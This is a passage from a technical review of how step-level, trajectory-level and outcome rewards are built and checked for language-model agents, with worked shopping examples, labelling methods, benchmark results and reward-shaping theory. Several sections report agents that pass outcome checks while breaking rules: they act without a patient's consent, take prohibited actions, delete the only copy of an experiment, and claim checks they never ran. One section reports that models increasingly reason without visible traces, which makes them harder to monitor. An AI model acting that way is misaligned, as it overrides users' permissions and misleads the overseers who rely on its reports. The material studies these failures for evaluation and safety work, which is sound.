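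For agents, the any-success rule can hide the most important differences between actions. In the earlier shop example, opening the product page led to success 70% of the time and ordering without looking 40% of the time. With 16 rollouts per action, both actions get a label of 1 more than 99.9% of the time. Their average success rates would tie or come out in the wrong order only about one time in twenty.

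Averages are noisy but correct in the long run, so a reward model trained on many similar steps can learn the true rate. The any-success rule is biased, and more data won't remove the bias. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the true success rate as unknown and updates a prior belief about it. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, one success in 16 rollouts gives an estimated rate of about 11%, but the any-success rule gives that step the same label as one with 16 successes.

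Averaging rollout results also discards the number of rollouts. One success in two and eight in sixteen both give 0.5, although the second is much stronger evidence. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) argues for training on the count, "K successes in N tries", instead. This makes no difference if the model outputs a single probability and N is always the same, because the log-likelihood of the count is then N times the usual training objective plus a constant. The count helps if N varies or if the model also has to estimate how reliable its score is.

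### Averages over whole runs

Rollouts from the middle of a run require an environment that can return to that point. Choudhury avoids this by always starting from the beginning. The current policy attempts each task several times, and a table G(s, a) collects all runs that took action a after history s. The label is the average return of those runs from that step on:

Q̂(s, a) = (1/|G(s, a)|) Σ_runs Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ rₖ,

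where k runs from the current step t to the end, rₖ is the reward at step k, and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for success, the label is the share of those runs that succeeded. If four runs took the same action after the same history and three succeeded, it is 0.75. With γ below 1, success counts for less the more steps it takes. Choudhury rescales the labels to lie between 0 and 1 and trains the model's score q to minimise

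−[Q̂ log q + (1 − Q̂) log(1 − q)].

Starting afresh also accounts for chance better, because each run gets its own observations and the average covers randomness in both the environment and the agent, as Q requires. Rollouts that resume after an observation keep that observation fixed. In the shop, opening the page has a Q of 0.70, but rollouts that start after the page has shown the right mug would average 0.80. Xi and colleagues resume from the state after the action in their rollout baseline, which gives Q only because they assume a predictable environment.

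The weakness of Choudhury's table is that runs share an entry only if they match exactly, and runs soon diverge. Each round of training used 10,000 runs across ALFWorld's 3,257 training games, or about three per game if spread evenly. When only one run passed through a step, the label is just that run's result, and any averaging across runs has to come from the reward model.

Choudhury also tried labels that only compare actions. When the table contained two actions from the same history whose values differed by at least a set margin, the better one became the preferred example in a Bradley–Terry loss. This required repeated visits to the same history, which left much less training data.

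### Tree search with visit counts

For AgentRM, Xia and colleagues arranged the runs for each task in a tree, so that runs with the same opening steps share them. Each node is a history s with an estimated value V(s) and a visit count N(s). The search repeats four operations 40 times:

1. Starting at the root, it moves to the child with the highest V(child) + 0.5 √(log N(parent)/(1 + N(child))) until it reaches a node with no children. The second term favours children with few visits.
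2. The agent samples five next actions there, and identical ones are merged.
3. From each new node the agent finishes the task once, always taking its most likely next token. The result is the node's first value.
4. The new values update the averages and visit counts of the nodes above.

If a node with value V and count N gains m children, its new value is

(N × V + the sum of the children's values)/(N + m),

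and its count becomes N + m. Suppose a node has a count of 1 and a value of 1 because its only rollout succeeded. The search adds five children, of which two succeed. The value falls to (1 + 2)/6 = 0.5, and the count rises to 6. Xia and colleagues discarded nodes with fewer than three visits and used the remaining values as labels.

These values only approximate the agent's success rate. The search returns to promising branches, so good continuations count for more than they would in ordinary runs. Merging identical actions can also distort the average. If four of the five samples are the same successful action and the fifth is a failure, the policy's success rate is about 0.8, but merging leaves two children with an average of 0.5.

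### Temporal-difference estimates

Temporal-difference learning labels each step using the reward model's own scores for later steps, so it needs no rollouts from the middle of a run. If a step scores 0.5 and the next one scores 0.7, the run is going better than expected at the first step, so the first score was probably too low.

Xi and colleagues sample 16 complete runs per task. Write Mₜ for the model's current score of step t. The temporal-difference error is

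δₜ = rₜ + γMₜ − Mₜ₋₁,

where rₜ is zero until the run ends. Generalised advantage estimation adds up the errors from step t onwards, with less weight on later ones, and gives the label:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Q̂ₜ = Âₜ + Mₜ₋₁.

The last step's label is simply the final reward, R. To see what the other labels are made of, set γ = 1 and count R once, in place of the model's score for the last step, T. Most terms then cancel, leaving a weighted average:

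Q̂ₜ = (1 − λ)(Mₜ + λMₜ₊₁ + … + λᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹M_T₋₁) + λᵀ⁻ᵗR.

Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95. In a successful four-step run where the model currently scores the first three steps 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60, the first step's label is 0.05 × (0.50 + 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.9025 × 0.60) + 0.857 × 1 = 0.93. The remaining labels are 0.95, 0.98 and 1. If the run had failed, the four labels would have been 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.

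In short runs, every step gets a label close to the run's final result. A poor step in a run that succeeds by luck still gets a high label, and the model can learn that the step is poor only from similar steps in other runs that get low labels. In longer runs, the model's own scores matter more. The final reward makes up 77% of the first label in a six-step run, 38% in a 20-step run and only 4% in a 64-step run. Early labels in long runs can therefore be badly wrong while the model is inaccurate, but Xi and colleagues recompute the labels for every batch, so they improve as the model does. Raising λ would reduce this bias but make each label depend more on chance events in a single run.

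*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to mathematics. It labels a step by adding the rewards of the next n steps to the model's score n steps ahead, with n between 1 and 3. The step rewards depend on length as well as correctness and can lie far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the method clips labels to that range. The resulting scores changed more smoothly from step to step than those of a conventional reward model. Smoother scores aren't necessarily more accurate, since a score should drop sharply when an agent makes a serious mistake such as deleting the wrong file.

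### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues train their model on two quantities. "Promise" is Q, and "progress" is the advantage, Q − V. In a predictable environment with no reward before the end, the value of a position equals the Q of the action that led to it, so progress is the change in Q from one step to the next. The loss has a term for each:

L_Q = E[½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)²]

L_A = E[((Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁))²]

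L = L_Q + βL_A, with β = 1.

Suppose two consecutive steps have labels of 0.70 and 0.80. A model that scores them 0.60 and 0.70 is too low by 0.10 both times but gets the change right, so its progress error is zero. A model that scores them 0.60 and 0.90 has the same promise error, because each score is still off by 0.10, but it predicts a change of 0.30 instead of 0.10, which adds (0.20)² = 0.04 to the loss. Matching every label would make both terms zero, so the progress term changes how heavily the loss penalizes different errors but not the scores the model is trained to predict. Removing the progress term lowered the agent's results in a test by Xi and colleagues.

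In an unpredictable environment, the change in Q also includes luck. When the shopping agent opens the page, Q is 0.70. If the page shows the right mug, buying it has a Q of 0.80. The progress label for the purchase is then +0.10, but its true advantage is zero, because the value had already risen to 0.80 when the page loaded.

### What the labels cost

Xi and colleagues compared their temporal-difference labels with rollout labels. To produce the rollout labels, they took one run per task and made 16 rollouts from each step of that run. The mathematics row is for the same methods on school problems.

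| Task | Tokens for rollout labels, relative to temporal-difference labels | Best of 64 attempts: rollout / temporal-difference | Beam search, 8 × 8: rollout / temporal-difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1.9× | 72.0 / 74.0 | 70.5 / 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 2.8× | 93.1 / 94.4 | 88.3 / 89.8 |
| Mathematics | 1.5× | 65.0 / 74.7 | 70.1 / 73.4 |

Rollout labels took more compute to produce and led to lower scores on every task. But they used the any-success rule, which with 16 rollouts gives nearly every workable step a label of 1. Averaging the same rollouts might have narrowed the gap. The labels also came from one starting run per task instead of 16, so the training data was less varied. The agent test sets were small, with 100 tasks for WebShop and 90 for BabyAI, so some of the differences amount to one or two tasks.

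The difference in the amount of text generated is more robust, and it grows with the length of the run. If every run takes T steps of equal length, 16 rollouts from each step generate about (T − 1)/2 times as much text as 16 complete runs. The measured ratios fit runs of about five steps on WebShop and six or seven on BabyAI. For a software-repair run of 64 steps, the ratio would be about 32. Oh and colleagues call rollouts from each step unreliable, and infeasible for complex, long tasks.

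| Method | Sampling for each task | What the environment must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout baseline of Xi and colleagues | One run, then 16 rollouts from each step | Resuming from any step |
| Whole-run averages of Choudhury | About 3 runs per round on ALFWorld | Starting again |
| Tree search of Xia and colleagues | Up to 200 greedy rollouts | Resuming from any node |
| Temporal-difference labels of Xi and colleagues | 16 runs | Starting again |

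For many real tasks, the last column matters more than the number of runs. A developer can give an agent a fresh copy of a code repository, but can't easily restore a live shop to its state at turn 12.

### Labels from an expert

All these automatic methods need a way to tell whether a run succeeded. Choudhury's InversePRM doesn't need one and learns from expert demonstrations instead. It labels the expert's steps 1 and the agent's steps 0, and trains the reward model to tell them apart.

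The classifier doesn't use Q directly. Q is the expected total of all rewards from a step onwards, so subtracting the total from the next step onwards leaves the reward for this step alone:

d = Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next history and a′ is an action that the agent's current policy samples there, even when the step came from the expert. The loss is

−E_expert[log σ(d)] − E_agent[log(1 − σ(d))].

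Choudhury prints a plus sign before the second term, which would push the scores of the agent's steps towards the expert's label. The minus sign follows from the paper's description of the labels, which are 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the agent's. After each round, the agent trains on the new Q, and its latest runs are added to the label-0 set, alongside those of all its earlier versions.

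In the ALFWorld experiment, the expert was another language model, which solved 91% of the test tasks and supplied 10,000 demonstrations. The labels record who took a step, not whether it was good, so an expert's mistake gets a 1 and a sensible step by the agent gets a 0. If both take the same step equally often, the classifier can do no better than give it a probability of 0.5. This happens more often as the agent improves, and the remaining differences may be in wording.

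Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this kind of split teaches a model to recognise style instead of good reasoning. They label the agent's whole text positive if its final answer matches the expert's, and negative otherwise. They also label deliberately corrupted copies of the expert's text negative, so expert style alone no longer earns a high score. They tested the method on question answering. For the shopping agent, the equivalent check would be whether it bought the same mug as the expert, which reintroduces a rough outcome check.

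### Why labels go stale

A rollout label depends on what the agent does after the step. Opening the product page was worth 0.70 because an agent that saw the wrong mug went back and kept looking, and then succeeded 60% of the time. For a careless agent that buys whatever is on the page, opening it is worth only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, no more than ordering without looking. For an agent that searches better and succeeds 80% of the time after seeing the wrong mug, it is worth 0.80. A label of 0.70 is therefore wrong for both of these agents, even though the click is the same.

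Training changes the policy, so the labels gradually go out of date. Choudhury deals with this by penalising the new policy for moving away from the one that produced the latest runs, then collecting new runs and retraining the reward model before the next round. The penalty limits how outdated the labels can become within a round, but each round requires 10,000 new runs.

The mathematics results of Wang, Li and colleagues are consistent with this. Before reinforcement learning, choosing among 256 solutions with their reward model beat a majority vote by 3.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and by 2.2 points on MATH. After the solver had trained against a reward model of this kind, the lead on GSM8K shrank to 1.0 point, and on MATH the reward model did 1.2 points worse than the majority vote. They suggest that the original reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger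 solver. Part of the change may be because majority voting works better when the solver is right more often.

Old labels can still be useful. Xia and colleagues trained AgentRM only on runs by an 8-billion-parameter model, but using it to choose among five finished attempts also improved a 70-billion-parameter agent. Choosing depends only on the order of the scores, so it can work even if they are all too low. Training the agent requires more accurate scores, because the agent moves towards whatever the reward model overrates.

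How much of the completer's effect on a label counts as error depends on what the label is for. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats correctness as a property of the step itself, so a success after a wrong step is a false positive, and a failure after a right step is a false negative. The paper lowers the labels of steps that the completer later corrected, then uses the reward model to revise other labels that it predicts with high confidence are wrong. This raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 27 points for telling right steps from wrong ones. But if an agent can recover from a bad click, the chance of recovery is part of the click's value, and removing it would make the label a worse estimate of Q.

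### Newer sources of labels

Some work in 2026 tries to avoid rollouts. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) measures how much a step raises the probability that a language model gives to the right answer compared with a wrong one. This method takes over 80% less labelling time and computation than rollouts. It suits mathematics, where the right answer is a short piece of text. Many agent tasks instead result in a changed database or a working program, so there may be no such text to score.

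Language models can also grade steps directly. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatically generated labels can be less reliable than human labels or a language model's judgements, and filtering by consensus helps. One way to filter is to check rollout labels against a language-model judge. Agreement between the two is useful evidence that a label is correct, as long as they don't make the same mistakes.

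Pisano and Navigli instead generate problems for which a program can compute the labels. They use PDDL, a formal language that lists the possible actions, when each is allowed and what it changes. In every state, the method draws several random actions, labels them, and turns them into English with templates. It then takes the best action and repeats the process until it reaches the goal. A planner that is guaranteed to find a shortest solution sorts the actions into five classes:

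| Action | Label |
|---|---|
| Not allowed in the current state | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Means that the best plan must return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Allowed, but not part of any best plan | 0.75 |
| Part of at least one best plan | 1 |

This produced about 985,000 labelled steps from 14,714 problems, including block stacking, parcel delivery and sliding puzzles, using only ordinary processors. The labels don't depend on any agent's policy, so they stay valid when the policy changes. But they also don't estimate a particular agent's chance of success, because a weak agent may be unable to follow the best plan.

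The classes are exact, but the scores assigned to them are a choice, and some look wrong for agents. An action that isn't allowed often wastes only a turn, while one that makes the goal unreachable loses the task. Q would be much higher for the disallowed action, but these labels give it the lower score. The English in the examples is also stilted, so Pisano and Navigli mix them with PRM800K or the data of Wang, Li and colleagues. Someone also has to write the rules of each world in full, which is practical for stacking blocks but not for a live shop whose prices change without notice.

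## What step, trajectory and outcome rewards can each verify

Two reward models can score the same step differently without either being wrong, because their labels measure different things. The table applies six kinds of reward to the shopping runs. The agent checked the product page in runs A and C but not in run B. Only run C failed, because the page showed an old price.

| Reward | What it tests or estimates | Run A | Run B | Run C |
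|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Colour and price in the order record | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Outcome reward model that reads the order confirmation | Whether the outcome check will pass | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Step model trained on rollouts | Chance of success if the agent makes this purchase | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Step model trained on correctness labels | Whether the agent had good grounds for the purchase | Sound | Unsound | Sound |
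| Trajectory-level model | The result and the work, as far as the record shows them | Careful, right mug | Right mug, page never checked | Careful, over the limit |
| Fixed check of intermediate work | Whether the agent quoted a price from the product page before paying | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The entries for the learned models show what an accurate model would output. The two step models score the purchase before the agent sees its result.

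### The result and a prediction of it

The outcome check verifies that the mug is blue and cost less than $10. It doesn't show how the agent bought the mug, and it covers only the properties its developer decided to test. If the agent had also signed the user up for a paid delivery plan, a script that reads only the mug's order record would still pass the run.

An outcome reward model only predicts the result of the check, and its training labels don't separate run A from run B, since both passed. A model trained on such labels can still learn something about the steps. In mathematics, Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome-supervised model agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but agreed with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer.

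They also warn that mathematics may be a special case, because wrong steps there seldom lead to right answers. In the shop, ordering without looking succeeds 40% of the time. A careless step is therefore much weaker evidence of failure, and learning to detect it improves an outcome model's predictions less.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues also measured how often a right answer comes with faulty reasoning. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the set of school problems, in several ways. For each version, people checked the steps of its solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly. The last column gives the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

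| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
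| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two versions differ by about a point in final-answer accuracy, but the one trained only on final answers reached right answers through faulty solutions much more often. The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters found one, 7.9% of that version's right answers had faulty solutions, compared with 4.8% for the other. If one rater is enough, the figures are 31.7% and 18.0%.

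One of its solutions was to a problem asking how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. The answer, 12, is right, so an outcome check would correctly pass it.

Training against an outcome reward model instead of the final-answer reward cut the share of faulty solutions from 12.4% to 5.5%. This fits the finding that the outcome model had partly learned to recognise correct steps. The best system, which first imitated human solutions and then trained against an outcome reward model, got 12.7% of final answers wrong, and 3.4% of its solutions with right final answers had faulty steps. The best earlier results were 16.8% and 14.0%, respectively.

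A little over two years later, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen laboratory found the same problem in a stronger mathematics model. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they had people check solutions with right answers from four sets of problems. A substantial share contained wrong steps, and the share was higher on harder problems. Most step-level reward models also missed such errors. On 521 solutions with a right answer and a known wrong step, the two models the team released found the error 54% and 58% of the time, while no other model averaged more than 38%.

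### The chance of success and the correctness of a step

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to a confusion between two kinds of model. A verifier checks whether the current step is correct, while a value model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. Developers who train on rollout labels get a value model, even if they call it a process reward model.

The Qwen team trained reward models on different labels and tested them in two ways. In the first test, each model chose one of eight solutions to each problem. In the second, it had to identify the first wrong step in a solution or indicate that there was none. The F1 score for the second test is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on those without.

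| Source of labels | Training examples | Right answers, best of eight | Finding the first error (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors and used the least data, while the one trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels was best at choosing solutions. The second result is much weaker than the first, because the four models scored within 1.6 points of each other and a simple majority vote, at 66.2%, beat them all. The comparison with human labels also doesn't isolate the effect of the label source, because the data differed in other ways. The comparison between rollouts and the language-model judge is the cleanest because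 both labelled the same solutions, and the judge's labels were clearly better for finding errors.

The gap depended on problem difficulty. The model trained on Qwen rollout labels had a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels on GSM8K (74.0 against 68.2), but a much lower F1 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems (19.8 against 44.3). On Omni-MATH, it accepted only 54% of the error-free solutions, compared with 86% for the model trained on human labels. One likely reason is that on hard problems the completer often fails even from a correct step, so correct steps get low labels.

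The best labels also depend on whether the goal is to estimate value or to judge correctness. The any-success rule gives a biased estimate of Q, but it worked better than stricter rules for judging correctness in mathematics. When the Qwen team required more of the eight rollouts to succeed before calling a step correct, performance fell on both tests. One success is good evidence that the right answer was still reachable after the step, even if the other seven rollouts failed, because those failures may only mean that the problem is hard.

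It also changes how to combine step scores into a score for a whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Multiplying estimates of eventual success is a mistake, because each estimate already accounts for all the remaining steps. In run A, opening the page has a Q of 0.70 and the purchase has a Q of 0.80. The agent's chance of success at the purchase is the last score, 0.80, and the product, 0.56, is not a meaningful probability. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the last score worked best for models trained on rollouts, and the product or the minimum for models trained on judged steps. Xi and colleagues use the last score for their agents.

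A process reward model can end up scoring the answer instead of the steps, even when developers combine its step scores by the minimum or the product. In four widely used models, the lowest score in a solution fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, more than 40% of the time. That step's score then largely determined which solution ranked highest. Conversely, an outcome reward model can detect errors in individual steps. The Qwen team tested one on partial solutions and found that it located errors better than seven of the eleven process reward models in the comparison, though its F1 was only 38.9.

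Some methods deliberately define a step's correctness by the final result. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) scores each step by the probability that it makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step did. If these probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0 in a three-step solution, its chance of ending in the right answer is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72. Under this definition, a solution that ends in the right answer contains no bad step, so neither the face-mask solution nor run B in the shop would contain one. Run C would have to contain one, although the agent acted sensibly throughout.

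### Why agent steps often lack a clear right or wrong

Correctness is harder to define for an agent's steps. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to mark a step as a major mistake if its content was wrong, or if the solver could no longer reach the right solution without undoing it. The second criterion would make every click on a wrong link a major mistake, because the agent has to go back, even when the back button works and the click does little harm.

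Steps that gather information are also difficult to grade because a reasonable step may not find anything useful. An agent that opens a promising page and finds the wrong item, a red mug, has not made an error, since it had to open the page to find out. Many agent tasks have several good routes, and a step that wastes time on one route may be essential on another.

Estimating Q avoids these difficulties. A click on the wrong link lowers the expected reward only by as much as the lost turn reduces the chance of success. But even a good estimate of Q can give careless work a high score when such work usually succeeds. If the first search result were the right mug at the right price 95% of the time, ordering it without checking anything would score 0.95.

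The drawback is more serious when a rule does determine whether a step is right. Suppose an agent must ask for a patient's permission before sending medical records to a clinic, and one patient in ten refuses. If the outcome check tests only whether the clinic received the records, an agent that asks succeeds 90% of the time and an agent that doesn't ask succeeds every time. A perfectly accurate step model trained on that check would score sending the records without asking higher than asking first. More rollouts would only reinforce this ranking. To correct it, the developer has to add permission to the outcome check or judge it separately.

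### What the record of a whole run can show

A model that reads the whole trajectory can look for faults that appear only when one part is compared with another. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes four such comparisons for customer-service agents.

| Test | What it compares | A failure in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The rules and the agent's actions | The agent buys without the confirmation that the rules require |
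| Policy faithfulness | The rules and what the agent tells the user about them | The agent promises free returns that the shop doesn't offer |
| Execution consistency | What the agent claims to have done and its actual tool calls | The agent claims to have checked the price but never opened the page |
| Data faithfulness | What the tools returned and what the agent reports | The page gave a price of $9 and the agent reports $8 |

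They applied these tests to three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, along with two tests of whether the agent respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes failed at least one test, depending on the model and the domain. GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own, so the exact shares depend on its judgement. A manual review of 131 cases confirmed that each model had its own pattern of failures. The review also found faults in the benchmark, including contradictory rewards and simulated customers whose behaviour produced accidental successes.

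*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, November 2026) avoids relying on a judge by using a program to check every action as the agent takes it. It simulates 47 real cases from patient advocacy, the work of helping people get care that a clinician has recommended. In one case, the agent has to get a patient a new walker by finding out which insurance plan pays, obtaining a prescription and placing the order. The program checks that the agent has any permission the action needs, has confirmed the facts it relies on, and is not doing anything the case prohibits.

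Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs across 14 recent models, but they broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921 runs (28%). In 164 runs they lacked a necessary permission, most often the patient's consent. In 126 they acted or wrote something without the required evidence, and in 88 they took a prohibited action. Some runs had more than one kind of failure.

Checking only outcomes would also give a misleading comparison of the models. Claude Opus 5 reached all required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but both did so while following all the rules in 52.5%. Each of these figures has a margin of error of more than ten points because there were only 47 cases. Still, the gap between reaching the outcomes and reaching them within the rules is hard to dismiss, because it appears in all 14 models.

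*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found an even higher rate. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect outcome score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. But in the full set of 140 runs, 449 of the 723 violations were cases of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the system instructions forbade but which often makes no difference to the customer. The three studies count different rules, so their percentages aren't comparable. All three found runs that passed the outcome check but that a reader with the rules and the full record would question.

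How much a reward model can verify from a trajectory depends on what the developer records. Cao and colleagues point out that ordinary logs list the tools an agent called and the inputs it gave them. To judge whether the agent's messages were true, a reward model also needs the messages, the rules in force and everything the tools returned. Side effects can be even harder to judge. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which the agent deleted the only copy of an experiment. The log contains the deletion command, but a reward model could detect the harm only if something else in the record showed that there was no other copy.

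Programs can't verify everything either. The cases in *BABA-Bench* include 134 rules of conduct that Vasudevan and colleagues left out of the grade because applying them requires judging what the agent wrote. A trajectory-level model could try to apply these rules, while the program checks permissions and prohibited actions.

### Fixed checks of intermediate work

Developers can use programmed checks to train agents as well as to grade them. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) presents verifiers for four kinds of task. Each verifier looks for artifacts, pieces of intermediate work that a program can test, such as a quotation or an equation. It scores each artifact by a fixed rule and assigns the resulting score to the step that produced it. It does not sample rollouts or estimate the chance of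 success, and an artifact's score does not depend on unrelated reasoning or on whether the final answer is correct.

| Task | What the verifier tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | The quoted sentence appears in the cited passage, and the agent's search or answer matches what it said the quotation supports | Whether the sentence really supports the answer |
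| Programming | The record refers to the right version of the code, and rerunning the developer tests gives the recorded results | How the code behaves on other inputs |
| Questions about images | The cropped region comes from the original image and can be reproduced, and the answer matches the agent's stated claim | Whether the agent understood what the region shows |
| Mathematics | The numerical equations in the text are true | Whether they are the right equations |

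Xu and colleagues write that "a passing local check establishes only the property tested by its rule". One of their examples asks for the sum of the tenth terms of all sequences of whole numbers that start at 4, rise by a constant amount and include both 24 and 34. The constant must divide both 20 and 30, so it can be 1, 2, 5 or 10. Each tenth term is 4 plus nine times the constant, so the four terms add up to 4 × 4 + 9 × 18 = 178. The verifier confirms the arithmetic in each line. If the agent forgot the constant 10, it would write 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 and 4 × 3 + 9 × 8 = 84. Both equations are true, so every check would pass even though the answer is wrong.

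The verifier for document questions has a similar gap. In another example, the agent must name a 2014 animated film that features a song by Leah McFall. It quotes a sentence from a page about the song, which gives the film as *The Book of Life*, and submits that title. The verifier confirms that the sentence is on the page and that the submitted title matches the title the agent linked to that sentence. An agent that quoted a real sentence about another film and submitted that film's title would also pass both checks.

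During training, the check results add up to a process score P between 0 and 1 for the whole run. The outcome check gives a score E, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total reward is

R = wE + (1 − w)P.

For the first 50 of 500 training updates, w is 1, so only the outcome counts. After that, the method draws w at random between 0 and 1 for each group of four attempts at the same task. It trains the agent with GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the group average. With outcome rewards alone, the agent learns nothing from a group in which all four answers are right, because the rewards are all the same. The process score can still favour the attempts with better evidence.

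The formula can also give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. A wrong answer whose checks all pass receives 1 − w, while a right answer with no passing checks receives w. The wrong answer therefore receives more whenever w is below 0.5, which is half the time after the first 50 updates. Such extreme pairs may be rare.

The main results are for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, with a 4-billion-parameter model.

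| Training | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 46.78% |
| Process score only, from matching human-marked evidence | 47.27% |
| Standard GRPO, outcome only | 57.73% |
| Outcome plus a language-model judge | 58.28% |
| Outcome plus fixed checks | 60.18% |
| Outcome plus matching human-marked evidence | 61.40% |

Adding the fixed checks raised accuracy by 2.45 points, or about 180 more correct answers on the 7,405 test questions. That gain is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, but each figure appears to come from a single training run, so part of it could be variation between runs. Similar gains with a 9-billion-parameter model (63.20% to 66.67%) and with a different training method, PPO (55.10% to 57.60%), make that explanation less likely. Rewarding evidence alone barely improved on the untrained agent, even though people had already marked the right evidence. In this experiment,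 checking intermediate work helped only when the result was checked too.

The fixed checks beat the language-model judge on four of five benchmarks. The judge did better on MATH-Vision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, scoring 35.20% to the checks' 34.54%. Xu and colleagues suggest that their image checks test where a crop came from but not what it means. The judge was a fairly small model, with 9 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have done better on the other four benchmarks.

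Despite the paper's title, the runs were short, with at most four steps on HotpotQA and five on any task. The experiments measured only final answers, so they are evidence that rewarding well-supported steps helps an agent get more answers right, but not that its right answers are better supported than before. Testing that would require a measure like the one Uesato and colleagues used, the share of right answers with faulty steps.

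### Reasoning that the agent does not write down

A reward model can judge an agent's thoughts only if they appear in the text. Uesato and colleagues noted that even written reasoning doesn't necessarily match the computation that produced the answer. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A correct written argument may therefore omit what determined the answer, and an agent that writes no argument wasn't necessarily careless.

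Tests of actions are more reliable, because the agent has to act through tools that leave a record. The log of run B contains no visit to the product page, whatever reasons the agent gave for ordering. A check that requires the agent to quote the price before paying also works without access to its thoughts. If the agent correctly quotes $9, the developer knows that it had the price available when it paid, but not that the price affected its decision.

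## What theory says about step rewards and outcome rewards

Even an accurate step score can make an agent worse if training adds it to the final reward in the wrong way. Reinforcement-learning theory, some of it much older than language-model agents, gives conditions under which step rewards are safe. It also shows the limits of what an imperfect score can achieve when used to choose among attempts, and helps determine whether scoring steps reduces the number of runs an agent needs to learn from.

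### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) recounts the case in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), a paper that offers a remedy.

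The remedy starts with a potential, Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For an agent, the state can be the history hₜ. With no discounting (γ = 1), the intermediate potentials cancel, so the extra rewards for a T-step run add up to Φ(h_T₊₁) − Φ(h₁). If Φ is zero when the run ends, the total is −Φ(h₁), which is the same for every attempt from the same starting point.

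Suppose the shopping agent takes four steps, and Φ is its chance of success at each point. The last two columns add the final reward, which is 1 if the purchase succeeds and 0 if the price has changed.

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Extra reward | Total reward if it succeeds | Total reward if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the mug | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Opens the page, sees blue and $9 | 0.55 | 0.80 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
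| Adds the mug to the basket | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Whole run | | | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

The total reward for success is still exactly 1 higher than for failure, but the agent now receives some of it at the search and the product page. Going in circles adds no net reward, because any step that lowers Φ subtracts as much as the return to the earlier level adds.

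The proof also covers environments that respond at random. The value of the best policy satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

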